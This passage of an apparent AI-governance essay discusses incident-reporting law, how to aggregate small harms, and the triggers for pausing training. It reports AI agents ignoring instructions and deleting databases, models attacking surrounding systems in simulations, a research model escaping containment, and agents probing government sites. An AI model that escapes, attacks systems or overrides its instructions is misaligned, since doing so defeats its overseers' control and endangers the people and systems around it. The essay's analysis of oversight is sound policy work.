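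Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only once these facts are established, even though a regulator often needs an investigation to establish them. The objection is strong because reporting places little burden on a company, so it makes sense to require it at a much lower level of certainty than a fine or a ban.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU law does not require an independent investigation of such incidents or require developers to share the lessons with each other. The brief recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that outsiders investigate the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their operator, and plan repairs that a regulator would check. The brief also suggests trying out legal protection for companies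 that report early and candidly.

Near-miss reporting might have brought the June 27 alert to a regulator's attention. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due by June 30. But OpenAI's staff saw the alert and did not recognise how serious it was, and a state office with only a short summary might not have recognised it either.

A duty to report every near miss individually would also overwhelm a regulator. The Axios count of problematic episodes at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere was in the tens of thousands. If each report took two hours, 20,000 of them would occupy more than 20 full-time staff for a year. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some information periodically in anonymous, aggregated form, with fast individual reports only for the worst events. If the periodic reports also included the number of runs, regulators could calculate rates.

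### Failures too small to report

Even a lower threshold would miss many small failures if the law treated each one separately. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the rules as of April 2026 and found that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act treat incidents separately. SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The EU AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but does not specify how to detect a pattern of smaller harms.

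One of their examples is the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 sexualised images per hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rank as a moderate harm on a severity scale, but the total harm was plainly severe. Another example is the large number of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis each week. There may be no single conversation that qualifies as a serious incident, and the problem does not begin at any one moment.

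Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria and applied them to ten cases. Under one criterion, they grouped incidents that share a cause and judged the group as a whole, which let them escalate both the Grok images and the distress among chatbot users. The result depended partly on judgement, because neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm on their numerical severity scale, and the scale could not combine several moderate harms.

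The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, already counts some related computer failures together. Incidents too small to report on their own can count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, effects in two or more EU countries and losses above €100,000.

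If a similar rule covered the invented company, one deleted database might cost too little to count, while three deletions with the same cause would pass the financial threshold. A bad update that destroyed 200 databases would cause losses 100 times the threshold. But ten unrelated deletions a month would not necessarily count together. That would depend largely on how a regulator defined a root cause, since "the model sometimes ignores its instructions" could describe nearly every failure by an agent.

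Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing another financial practice for harms that never stop. Banks expect some fraud all the time, so they track their losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would report an abnormal change in the rate of a harm. Suppose the invented company had to alert its regulator after any month with 20 or more serious failures. At its usual average of ten a month, chance alone would cause an alert about once in 24 years. If the average doubled, the alert would come within three months about 90% of the time. If it rose by half, to 15, the alert would take eight months on average.

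The tolerance should apply to failures per run as well as the total, because growing use alone could trigger an alert based on the total. It also needs an absolute limit. Without one, a company that had always destroyed ten databases a month, or even 50, could carry on indefinitely, because that rate would be normal for that company. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will choose their own baselines unless regulators first agree on common categories of harm. OpenAI measures signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", so nobody can combine their figures.

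SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report, starting in January 2027, with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to include runs, users or any other measure of exposure, so readers will not be able to calculate a rate. Because the threshold for a critical safety incident is so high, the report could also list no incidents for a year that included the Hugging Face breach. Large developers must separately send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the office, normally every three months. These summaries could contain more useful figures, but the law does not specify how to calculate them.

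### What makes a developer stop

Developers' own safety rules depend mostly on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition includes no probability that the model will cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level.

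A capability threshold lets a company act before it knows how often harm occurs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports only that the company could not rule out critical capability in Astra, and this was enough to trigger stricter controls. The company must still eventually decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not give a figure for this either.

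OpenAI had found that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a user who could make ten independent attempts, each with the test's average chance of being refused, would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, so the other safeguards still matter. In OpenAI's simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attacked the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. If there were 100 runs, Astra's true attack rate could still be as high as 3%.

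The 2026 pauses in training followed specific events. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new security requirements.

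One of the new measures changed what staff do when they are unsure. On June 27, they let the test continue. Automated monitors now look for signs of serious violations, and the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule fits the cost-loss calculation. If a pause costs $200,000 and an escape costs $20 million, pausing saves money on average whenever an alert has more than a 1% chance of being real, so as many as 99 in 100 pauses could be unnecessary. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

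Anthropic also paused some training. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

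OpenAI paused training again in late September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an internal research model that escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This condition includes no failure rate or test, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met it.

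A single event can nevertheless be a good reason to stop, because it can show that the developer's estimate was wrong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 95% chance that its agents escape once in a million runs and a 5% chance that they escape once in 10,000. An agent then escapes during the first 10,000 runs. The chance of an escape in that many runs was 1% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one, so the developer should now give the higher rate a 77% chance. It also needs to reassess any safeguards it had judged sufficient for the lower rate.

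Once a developer knows the rate well, it learns much less from another event. A developer that stopped after every escape would stop ten times as often if it did ten times as many runs with the same escape rate, and one with poor monitoring would rarely stop. A condition for resuming therefore needs to include either evidence about the rate, such as a number of runs without an escape under realistic conditions, or a repair to the specific weakness that the event revealed.

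### Whether uncertain figures are better than none

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to base regulation on it, and people had the same dispute about nuclear power. In 1975, a large American study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary.

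AI risk estimates rest on weaker evidence than that study did. Engineers knew how often pumps and valves failed, but AI failure rates measured before release may not hold for new models or uses. Assessors also cannot include failure paths that nobody has thought of, so the total risk can look lower than it is. And a company that calculates a risk of 1.2 in 10,000 against a legal limit of 1 in 10,000 has a strong reason to keep revising its assumptions until the result falls below the limit.

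Regulators can instead require safeguards that do not depend on a probability. Nuclear plants must cope with an accident even if any one active safety component fails, however reliable it is. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has designed its research networks on a similar principle, so that breaking into one part should not by itself give a model access to the internet. Some reporting rules work without probabilities too. The World Health Organization's rules require notification of even one case of smallpox anywhere. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require a report whenever a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, whether or not anyone is known to have been harmed.

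These safeguards are attractive because a company cannot weaken them by adjusting its risk calculations. But somebody still has to decide how many barriers are enough and which events belong on the list. For example, planning for one failed component rather than three implies that three simultaneous failures are too rare to justify the cost of protecting against them. Aviation regulators combine a fixed rule with a rate limit for failures that could destroy an airliner. No single fault may cause such a failure, and each such failure must also have a calculated rate of about one in a billion flight hours or less.

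The cost-loss rule can expose the figure behind a decision that seems to have none. Suppose a regulator declines to require a $10 million-a-year isolation system that would prevent 90% of a $1 billion loss. If it is comparing expected costs, it is acting as though the yearly chance of that loss is below

$10 million / (0.9 × $1 billion),

or about one in 90. The regulator may never have thought about this number, but people who disagree with the decision can now ask whether it is plausible. (The regulator might also have had other reasons, such as a lack of legal power, so the figure does not reveal what it believes.)

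This does not make anyone's estimate more accurate, but many decisions do not need an accurate one, because uncertainty matters only when the range of estimates includes the point at which the decision would change. If experts put the yearly chance of the $1 billion loss anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the regulator cannot tell from that range whether to require the $10 million system. But the range is enough to justify an equally effective system that costs $100,000, which is worth its cost at any yearly chance above one in 9,000.

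A risk assessment can also be useful when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. When regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe, the 1975 nuclear study identified small leaks and human mistakes as major sources of danger. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and slowly drained cooling water, and operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency supply. The NRC expanded its use of risk assessment after the accident.
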